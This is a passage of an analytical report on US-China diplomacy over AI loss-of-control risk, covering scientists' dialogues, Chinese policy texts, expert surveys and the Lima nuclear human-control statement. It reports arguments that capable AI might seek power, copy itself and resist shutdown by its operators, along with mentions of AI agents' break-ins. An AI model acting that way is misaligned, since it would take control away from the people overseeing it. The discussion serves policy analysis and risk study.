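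The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, was mainly about AI-driven attacks rather than loss of control. The signatories expected that criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. The statement mentions loss of control only near the end, as one of the later risks for which the trouble in cybersecurity should serve as a warning. The full text appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

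The signatories said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate against these attacks. This was probably the easier request, because both governments can agree, without admitting doubts about their own laboratories, that terrorists should not have such tools. Such an agreement gives each government little evidence of whether the other fears losing control. The signatories also wrote that some AI systems could now carry out offensive operations that once took specialists weeks, but they did not say whether this crossed the red line on cyberattacks set in Beijing two years earlier.

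The statements are published in English and Chinese, so officials in both capitals can read what is meant to be the same text. The translation of the London statement contains an error, though. In the English version, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while in the official Chinese version it is hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Mistranslating a number hardly matters here, but it would matter in an agreed threshold for stopping a training run.

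### Signatories with links to governments

Fu Ying and Xue Lan both signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. Fu is a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*. Xue, a dean at Tsinghua, has chaired an expert committee that advises the science ministry on AI governance. Both know people in offices with the power to stop a training run, though neither holds such an office.

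Two less famous signatories of the Shanghai statement, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, may matter more than the better-known ones. They work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. According to Concordia AI, CAICT has an important role in testing AI systems, advising on policy and setting standards. Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, took part in the meeting, which his laboratory co-hosted. IDAIS does not list him as a signatory, although two of his researchers signed.

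The hosts have official ties too. The Beijing Academy of AI, which co-hosted the 2024 meeting, has government backing, and several of its leaders signed. On the second day the participants presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. A news item on Slashdot called the officials' presence a sign of "tacit official endorsement". That seems fair if it means they endorsed holding the meeting, not every line of the text. Premier Li Qiang visited the academy two days after the meeting ended, but he discussed AI's importance for economic development, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #12*.

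After the Shanghai meeting, the scientists again took their statement to senior officials. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and later won a Nobel Prize, also met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member, and Long Teng, a vice-minister of science and technology. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, because he talked about it so much in public that week, but the official accounts mention safety only in general terms.

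Most Western signatories with government experience had already left office. Ed Felten, who signed at Ditchley, had been a deputy chief technology officer in the Obama White House. Sana Khareghani had run the British government's Office for AI. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, signed in Venice. Concordia AI counts British officials among the 24 signatories in Beijing, but nobody on IDAIS's list of the 24 is listed with a British government post. The serving officials IDAIS identifies for Venice came from Singapore.

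IDAIS lists no serving American official for its first four meetings, and its accounts of those meetings describe no session with the American government like the ones with Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai. So Chinese officials have heard directly from worried Western scientists, but American officials have had to read about the concerns of Chinese scientists.

### Similar words in official documents

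If an official document cites an IDAIS statement, its drafters at least knew of the statement. Similar wording is weaker evidence, because both texts might draw on the same older ideas. To establish that a statement caused a policy, a historian would need a drafter's testimony or papers showing that the policy changed after the statement arrived.

No Chinese official document is known to cite IDAIS, so the argument for its influence in Beijing rests on wording and timing. But in July 2023, three months before the Ditchley meeting, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, had already told the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments" and that he wanted to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur". Both phrases appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American institute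 that hopes for an international halt to advanced AI and so has a reason to look for encouraging quotations. If the similarity between Zhang's stop button and Ditchley's shutdown procedures shows any influence, it ran from the diplomat to the scientists.

In October 2023, before the Ditchley statement appeared, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议* called for AI to become safer and more controllable. "Controllable" is ambiguous in Chinese policy, since officials have long used it for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. It is therefore weaker evidence of fear of losing control of AI than the phrase for "slipping out of control", which became more common later.

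The closest match came in September 2024, six months after the Beijing meeting, when TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*. The framework lists among future risks the possibility that AI might copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. Replication and power seeking were the first two Beijing red lines. But the framework also warns that AI might become self-aware, which was not in the Beijing text, and Western writers had worried about self-copying, power-seeking machines for years. The framework's drafters may have read the red lines, or both texts may draw on the same earlier writing.

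Version 2.0 appeared in September 2025, two months after the Shanghai meeting, and made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. IDAIS had just drawn attention to the idea in China, but so had others. Zheng Nanning, a senior computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, warned in a speech that July that AI in charge of its own training could exceed "human forecasts and control". His name does not appear on any of IDAIS's lists up to that point. Whether he told the Politburo the same thing is not public, but his case shows that the fear could reach Chinese leaders by a route other than IDAIS.

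By July 2026 Xi Jinping himself was using this language. He told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as quoted by MIRI. On 14 September the authorities released version 3.0 of the framework. A day later a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Journalists had asked him about recent warnings by AI researchers, and he said that Beijing had noted remarks by "some in the US AI industry". His answer is better evidence that Chinese officials follow what worried Westerners say than similar wording is, although these Westerners were talking to the American public.

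The case that IDAIS had influence is strongest below the level of national governments. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe AI risks. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers including self-replication, strategic deception and AI research without human control, and a companion report tested 18 models against them. Researchers at the laboratory had signed the Venice statement, which called for early-warning thresholds, and the head of Concordia AI signed the Shanghai statement. Because the same people worked on both the dialogues and the framework, IDAIS very likely contributed something to the framework. But the framework also resembles those of Western AI companies, and as a guideline for developers it has no legal force.

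Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives a similar account of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that presents itself as China's counterpart to Western AI safety institutes. Carnegie calls its creation a victory for Chinese policy entrepreneurs who had long warned about catastrophic risks, and evidence that ideas from abroad can spread into a different political system. A Chinese official later confirmed that the government had supported the association. This account of how scientists' fears spread is plausible, but IDAIS is only one of the channels through which they could have spread.

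The evidence is weaker in the West. The Ditchley statement came out a day before the Bletchley Declaration, too late to have much effect on a text that 28 governments had to approve. The Seoul ministers' concern about AI that deceives people or copies itself fits the Beijing red lines, which were then two months old, but it also fits the safety policies Western companies already had. A more specific link is that Zhang Peng, the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the red lines in March 2024, and in May Zhipu was the only company from mainland China to join the safety commitments that AI developers made at Seoul, though it might have joined even if he hadn't signed.

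*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, cites the Ditchley and Beijing statements and says that such efforts "have informed" official negotiations. Statements can inform negotiators without changing what they agree to. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) credit a different Track 2 dialogue, held between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua since 2019, with helping to prepare the American and Chinese governments' meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That dialogue concentrated on national security and put less effort into public statements, so its participants may have had more to offer the officials who were about to meet.

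### Other joint appeals

Three other texts of 2025 overlap with IDAIS in their signatories but ask for different things.

| Text | Who took part | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus, May 2025 | More than 100 experts from 11 countries | Research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of them |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | More than 200 scientists and politicians, including former heads of state | International red lines by the end of 2026 |
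| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Hundreds of public figures at its launch, including Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon | A ban on developing superintelligence until it has broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |

The Singapore text is the least demanding, and companies seem more comfortable with it. People from Huawei, Ant Group and Microsoft contributed to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). Their involvement is useful because no large Chinese developer reviewed Bengio's report. The Singapore priorities for research, which The Decoder describes in some detail, commit nobody to slowing down, but they rest on an interest that rivals share even when they distrust each other. Xue Lan explained this interest to Euronews (2025) by comparison with nuclear accidents, which rival governments do not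 want in each other's countries either.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* said that people would find it increasingly hard to exert meaningful control over AI in the coming years, but its possible prohibitions went well beyond that danger. *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) mentions bans on using AI to launch nuclear weapons or conduct mass surveillance. A government could accept the first ban without fearing a loss of control over AI, and Beijing would have other reasons to dislike the second.

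The Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban, is the bluntest of the three. An essay in Asia Times describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and building it is the declared goal of several leading companies. A ban would therefore be a major sacrifice for them and the American government. The many signatories, from Yao to Bannon, show that fear of superintelligence crosses national and party lines. The statement is poor evidence about either government, because hardly anyone who could impose the ban signed it.

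### What unofficial talks can do

The signatories of all these statements either selected themselves or were selected by friends. Bengio, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Russell and Yao signed all four IDAIS statements from 2023 to 2025. The philosopher Toby Ord, who signed in Beijing, told Silicon UK that he had found "remarkable agreement" there about the red lines, but the organisers had not invited people who dismissed the danger, which makes the agreement less surprising. The Chinese signatures show that some Chinese scientists are worried and that the authorities let them say so, but they do not show what most Chinese scientists think, let alone the Politburo.

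The statements are not binding. The signatories at both Ditchley and Beijing wanted developers to devote a third of their AI research spending to safety. A senior researcher at ByteDance and the head of Zhipu AI signed the Beijing statement, but neither company is known to spend close to that share.

The more serious objection is that a government can use the scientists to look cautious while it races. A publication from Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies, cites Chinese scientists' participation in safety talks as a sign of China's openness. An American sceptic could reply that Beijing gets this credit without giving anything up. The meetings do serve the state, since Chinese scientists can hardly host foreign colleagues and senior officials without permission. But a government that thought loss of control was a Western fantasy could have got the same credit by hosting talks about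 fairness or jobs. The choice to discuss loss of control is therefore weak evidence that somebody in authority takes it seriously, perhaps with a likelihood ratio only slightly above one.

Much of the criticism also judges the talks by a standard that suits treaties. The scientists can think aloud, which officials mostly cannot do. An American official who told a Chinese counterpart that nobody knew how to control the next generation of models would be making a damaging admission for the United States. Russell can say the same thing at a conference, and if he is wrong he can change his mind the next year without anyone in Beijing suspecting a trick. Officials can later borrow whatever proves useful, as Soviet officials may have done with the argument against missile defence.

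Scientists can also work on practical details before governments need them. During the Shanghai conference of July 2025, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and research centres at Oxford and Tsinghua held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Participants could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it. Such a group can compare what each side would count as an emergency, or who would answer a call from the other, without implying that either government expects an emergency. After Chernobyl, governments agreed more easily on reporting nuclear accidents because experts had already drafted guidelines.

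The scientists' main limitation is that they can vouch only for their own views. In Shanghai, Hinton could tell Chen Jining what he feared, but not whether anyone in the White House shared that fear.

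## Expert disagreement over whether control of AI could be lost

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, would have given Chen Jining very different advice. LeCun considers the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites both to show how far apart expert estimates can be. Rival governments can each find a qualified scientist to support almost any answer about the risk of losing control of AI.

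### What researchers answer when someone asks

AI Impacts, an American research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its latest results in September 2026, based on answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited 19,874 people who had published at leading venues and analysed 1,580 replies. It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. About a quarter of respondents gave at least 25%. Respondents disagreed about the pace of development. 34% would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, and another 34% if it developed more slowly.

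This question covers more than losing control, since a dictator who controls AI could also permanently take power from everyone else. The previous survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked some of its 2,778 respondents a narrower version, about disasters caused by people's inability to control AI. The median was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question. One person could not consistently give both answers, because losing control is only one way to reach the broader outcome. But different people answered the two versions, and many probably chose round numbers. Changing the wording moved the median as much as a year of AI progress did.

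Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, refused to take part in an earlier round of the AI Impacts survey because he thought its questions promoted the idea of an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it assigns different versions at random to check whether wording matters, and that all three versions produced medians of 5% or 10%. This is a fair answer to a complaint about wording, but it doesn't fully answer Dietterich, because all three versions ask about extinction.

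*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), by a team at University College London, reports on a survey of 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. The survey included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, and 4% named alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%.

The two surveys are compatible, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about fraud or unemployment. But an official who wants to play down the danger can quote the 3%, one who wants to raise the alarm can quote the 18%, and both would be citing large surveys of AI researchers.

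In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American group that studies prediction, asked its regular panel of experts how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. FRI's report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, gives the experts' median answers for two possible futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

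| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Much of the disagreement about danger is therefore about speed. However, these figures measure deaths, so they include deaths from misuse and leave out a permanent loss of control that killed few people.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. These estimates seem far more alarming, but a financial loss above $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and a bad cyberattack could cause that while people kept control of every AI system.

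Nearly all these answers predate the AI agents' break-ins of 2026. In October 2026, after the break-ins, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether a self-improving AI could become a major risk to humanity within five years, and 30% found this very plausible and another 33% somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. This is weak evidence of what the whole field thinks, because the poll was small and online, and respondents chose whether to answer.

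The evidence is thinnest for China, where rivals most need it. No comparable survey of Chinese AI researchers seems to exist. About 300 of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worked in China, but the questionnaire was available only in English. In *Survey*, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities and found that 80% expected AI to do more good than harm. The students ranked existential risk third among their concerns, after surveillance and misinformation, and 61% thought AI would not develop safely unless China and the United States cooperated. The sample did not include the experts who advise the Politburo.

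Individual Chinese scientists have expressed strong fears. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a Peking University paper arguing that an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds ever better AI, would by default end in catastrophe. But many AI researchers reject the idea of such an explosion, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and an American official cannot tell from one paper which view is typical in China. A survey in Chinese would cost very little compared with the intelligence work now needed to find out.

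### The concerned case

Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", though he also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes both remarks. His case rests more on an argument that he and Bengio have made in various forms than on the number.

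Companies are trying to build systems that are smarter than people and that act on their own instead of only answering questions. Training rewards such systems for behaviour that looks right, so nobody can be sure what goals they have learned. Whatever goal a system has, it can usually achieve more of that goal if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. A system clever enough to notice this would have a reason to resist its operators, even if it didn't hate them and wasn't conscious. If it were also better than they were at planning and persuasion, it might succeed.

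Bengio worries most about AI's agency, its ability to act. In March 2026 he told the Canadian House of Commons that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". In September, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, went further and described a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

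Some people who have built these systems are at least as worried. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Both spoke in interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and that people from safety teams are overrepresented.

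### The sceptical case

LeCun says that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will not lead to human-level intelligence because they lack a working model of the physical world and cannot properly plan. He can't rely on this argument to show that advanced AI will be safe, because it applies to only one design and he is trying to build a better one.

LeCun also argues that AI need not want power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, which shaped humans as social animals competing for survival, and that AI did not evolve that way. LeCun adds that engineers will build limits into the goals of future systems and improve them step by step, as they did with jet engine safety. Hinton's side would answer that a system can seek power because power is useful, without any inborn urge.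 The remaining questions are whether engineers can specify limits that a very capable system will not find a way around, and whether they will get a second attempt if the first fails.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI may transform the economy, but expect this to take decades because hospitals, banks and armies need time to adopt a new tool and learn where it fails. They also argue that intelligence alone does not give a system power, because people decide what it may do. People can restrict its permissions, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs, as they do with other dangerous machinery, and none of these measures depends on the system having good intentions.

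Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as highly speculative. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of harm than confine advanced AI to a few trusted organisations, because they think confining it would concentrate power and create new weak points. A government that accepts this argument would think a joint halt sacrifices a lot to avert an unlikely danger and could itself do harm.

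This seems to be the stronger sceptical argument, because it could hold even if AI becomes powerful. It depends on companies limiting what their agents can reach. The break-ins of 2026 are evidence that companies under pressure sometimes fail to do this, although they don't show that limits would not work. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on adoption staying slow, and a race between two governments is one of the things most likely to speed it up.

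*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, analyses debates about AI on a popular podcast. It traces the dispute over existential risk mainly to different beliefs about whether engineers determine how a complex system behaves or whether it develops behaviour that nobody intended. The two camps had similar moral values. This is mildly encouraging for diplomacy, since rivals who both want people to survive have a basis for discussion.

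### Why eight weeks of argument changed so little

In April and May 2023 the FRI brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried group were experts recommended by the project's funder and its contacts. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and the other two were experts. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) summarises the study, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* is the full report.

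The participants read, wrote forecasts and argued online for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. At the start, the median worried participant saw a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The median sceptic saw a 0.10% chance. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The debate caused little of this small change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to new political and public attention to AI.

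Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone did not explain their disagreement. They agreed that AI would probably surpass people at most economically important mental work by 2100, but differed on how soon AI would then have the power to shape the future. The worried group's median date for this was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause some very bad outcome within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

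The two groups' dates reflected different ideas about what counts as a good argument. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted predictions that required several steps of theory. The worried group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Aumann's theorem does not imply that people with such different starting points must agree.

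The researchers also asked both groups for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even this would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Another informative question was whether the participants' peers would change their views. People apparently wait for colleagues they trust to change their minds first, and governments may wait for their own scientists in the same way.

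The study had only 22 participants, too few to settle why experts in general disagree, and it took place before most of the evidence on AI agents existed. Still, the participants failed to converge in eight weeks with no national interest at stake, so a few seminars are unlikely to bring officials in Washington and Beijing to the same estimate of the risk.

Field's more hopeful explanation is that the disagreement may come partly from unfamiliarity with safety research. He surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool that somebody could always turn off, and considered catastrophic risks exaggerated. People in the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. Those who saw a tool tended to know less about safety research. Only 21% of all respondents knew instrumental convergence at least fairly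 well. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% believed that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, scientific exchanges that teach it could narrow the gap between governments. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, so their worry may explain their knowledge rather than result from it. Knowing about instrumental convergence was only weakly linked to taking catastrophe seriously, with a correlation of magnitude 0.23, and reading a short text about AI risk barely changed anyone's opinion. Ignorance also doesn't explain the scepticism of LeCun, who has argued publicly about instrumental convergence for years. A more useful finding for negotiators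 is that 77% of the respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who thought those risks overstated.

### How disagreement keeps governments apart

Because the experts disagree, each government can choose those who support what it already wants to do. An administration that wants to race can appoint people who agree with LeCun without misrepresenting the science. It may not notice that it has made a choice, since advisers who share its outlook will seem more sensible.

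When experts disagree, each government has to guess which ones its rival is listening to. Chinese officials know that Geoffrey Hinton is worried and that many American technologists are not, but they cannot see whose advice reaches the president. Americans face similar uncertainty about Zheng Nanning's briefing to the Politburo. Publishing another survey of experts would not help much, because it would create common knowledge of their disagreement rather than of the danger.

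Warnings can also look like attempts to slow a rival down. Tsinghua CISS argues that uncertainty has turned assessing AI risk into "strategic gamesmanship". It says American talk of existential risk from the most advanced models draws attention to Silicon Valley's products and makes American companies indispensable partners in controlling them. Trump has voiced a similar suspicion from the American side, that attacks on AI may serve China. Both suspicions are reasonable up to a point. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that viewers should be suspicious of her too, because the lab pays her.

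A warning is harder to dismiss as marketing when the person giving it resigns. International Business Times reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI, where he had worked previously, of "gambling with our lives". Giving up such a job is credible evidence of his own beliefs, but Beijing can learn almost nothing from it about what the White House believes.

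### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Even if the governments agreed that AI could escape control at some level of capability, they might not know which level. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg used a laboratory experiment with real money to test the effect of such uncertainty.

The players formed groups of ten, and each could contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool. The first ten chips cost a player €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip in the pool earned every player €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. Before contributing, players could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

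When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, most groups reached it. If the other nine had given 135 chips in total, the tenth player could avoid losing €15 by paying €6 for the last 15. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, made little difference.

Cooperation broke down when the threshold was uncertain. In this version, it was equally likely to be any value from 100 to 200 chips, so each additional chip within that range reduced the risk of disaster by one percentage point. That was worth €0.15 to the person who bought it, plus the usual €0.05, but an expensive chip cost €1. The same chip was worth €2 to the group of ten, so the players would together have done best to contribute all 200. Instead, most groups contributed fewer than 100, which made disaster certain. The players proposed ambitious targets, pledged less than those targets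 and contributed less than they had pledged.

A later experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), tested narrower ranges. By the same arithmetic, if the range is *w* chips wide, an extra chip is worth 15/*w* + 0.05 euros to its buyer. This covers the €1 cost only if *w* is below about 16, so cooperation should fail in wider ranges. The players behaved much as predicted. Groups often avoided disaster when the threshold lay between 145 and 155, but almost always failed when it lay between 140 and 160 or in a wider range.

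All the players had the same instructions and knew that a threshold existed, so ignorance of the danger cannot explain these failures. They had something close to common knowledge of the danger and still crossed the threshold. The experiments also suggest that rivals can cooperate if they disagree about how bad a loss of control would be, but not if they disagree about where it begins. Experts' views on where it begins for AI are far too wide-ranging, since some think control could fail within a few years and others think it never will.

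Governments differ from these players in some helpful ways. Two governments can watch each other more easily than ten players can, and they can respond over time, whereas each group made a single decision. They can also agree to treat a line, such as a ban on AI copying itself without permission, as the threshold. Both would then know where the line was, though it might be in the wrong place.

### Acting before the experts agree

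Governments arguably don't need the same estimate, as long as both consider the risk too large to ignore. A sceptic in the FRI's study said that a 1% and a 25% chance of mass death both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

Whether that holds depends on what the governments are supposed to do. In the coordination game, joint restraint was worth 4, and racing alone was worth 5 to a state that kept control. A government that sees a 25% chance of losing control prefers joint restraint if it values that loss at less than 1. If it sees a 1% chance, it must value the loss below −95 to prefer restraint, and at the sceptics' 0.12%, below about −830. Extinction may well be that bad, but leaders do not always weigh unlikely disasters by expected value, and a rival can hardly observe how they weigh them.

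Less demanding steps need much less agreement. According to MIRI, Xi called in July 2026 for "early warning and emergency response systems" for AI, and such systems are worth having whether the chance of losing control is 1% or 25%. The reply is convincing for measures like these but weaker for stopping a valuable training run.

The best historical support for the view that governments can act before experts agree comes from the ozone layer. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. American national assessments put the eventual loss at about 16% in 1979, but only 2% to 4% by 1984. Governments still adopted a general convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. In September 1987 they agreed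 in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFCs by half, while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the hole. The strongest evidence that CFCs were responsible came out a few weeks later.

The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Montreal Protocol, although Moscow obtained an exemption for factories it was already building. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, presents the treaty in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) as a deliberate decision to act under uncertainty. The governments agreed on limits for particular chemicals, which they could measure, without having to agree on how much ozone would disappear. They also agreed to regular reviews so that they could tighten the limits as the science improved, which they did in 1990.

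An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol's countable limits and reviews, but not its incentives. Barrett notes in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, because the cuts were cheap and would prevent many cancers. No country could expect to dominate the others by making more CFCs. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes persuaded China to join in 1991. Money and trade restrictions could not so easily bring Washington or Beijing into an AI treaty.

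Governments also had time to correct their mistakes with the ozone layer. Every tonne cut from CFC production prevented a little damage, so a partial cut was better than none, and the ozone hole was a visible warning before the worst harm. If LeCun is right, engineers will likewise fix AI's failures as they appear. Hinton and Bengio fear that the first unmistakable evidence of the danger may be a system that nobody can switch off.

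## Leaders' statements on human control of nuclear and military decisions

Governments can agree that a machine should not start a nuclear war even when they cannot agree on whether advanced AI might escape control. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that affirmation. Two years later, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on a much broader rule for military AI, but neither government has published its text.

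### How Beijing came to agree

Britain, France and the United States were the first to promise human control of nuclear weapons decisions. In June 2022 the British defence ministry wrote that Britain would keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. In a joint paper submitted that summer to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the three governments promised to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In October the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review made much the same promise for decisions by the president.

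In November 2023 the South China Morning Post reported that Biden and Xi were about to make a similar pledge at their summit in Woodside, California. They agreed only to hold talks on AI, which took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Earlier that month Paul Dean, an American arms control official, had publicly urged China and Russia to match the Western promise. Sun (2026) writes in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that the Geneva meeting made AI a standing item in talks between the two governments. That seems overstated, since no second round took place before Biden left office. In separate accounts of the meeting, the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions on their technology.

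In July Beijing suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In September, at a conference in Seoul (not the AI safety summit held there in May), about 60 countries endorsed a text on military AI that called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) describes the Lima agreement as coming "after months of reported resistance".

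The reasons for this resistance are uncertain. Chinese officials have long preferred a different promise, never to use nuclear weapons first, which Washington refuses to make. They also keep their command arrangements secret, and may have disliked adopting a formula written by three Western powers. None of this implies that Beijing wanted to let a computer launch its missiles. When reporters in Lima asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, whether the Chinese position had changed, he would say only that the two sides now had an agreement they had not had at Woodside (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

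### One sentence in three accounts

The American and Chinese governments published separate summaries, or readouts, of Biden and Xi's meeting in Lima, and the two leaders did not sign a joint statement. The White House published *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Beijing first released a short readout, which Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints beside the American text. It then released a fuller account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

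| Subject | American readout | Short Chinese readout | Fuller Chinese account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use | "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same, with "stressed" in place of "affirmed" | The same as the American |
| Risks of AI | "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety" | Absent | "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" |
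| Military AI | Develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Absent | Develop it with "a prudent and responsible attitude" |

Only the nuclear sentence appears in all three accounts, in wording so similar that negotiators had probably agreed on it beforehand. Each government could read the other's account, so it became common knowledge that both had endorsed the sentence. Chinese and American officials can now quote it to each other, and neither government can deny having accepted it.

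The short Chinese readout did not mention that the two leaders had agreed on a need to deal with the risks of AI. This omission is weak evidence that Beijing cared less about those risks, although American officials could have read it that way, because the fuller account included the missing points by the next day.

### What counts as human control

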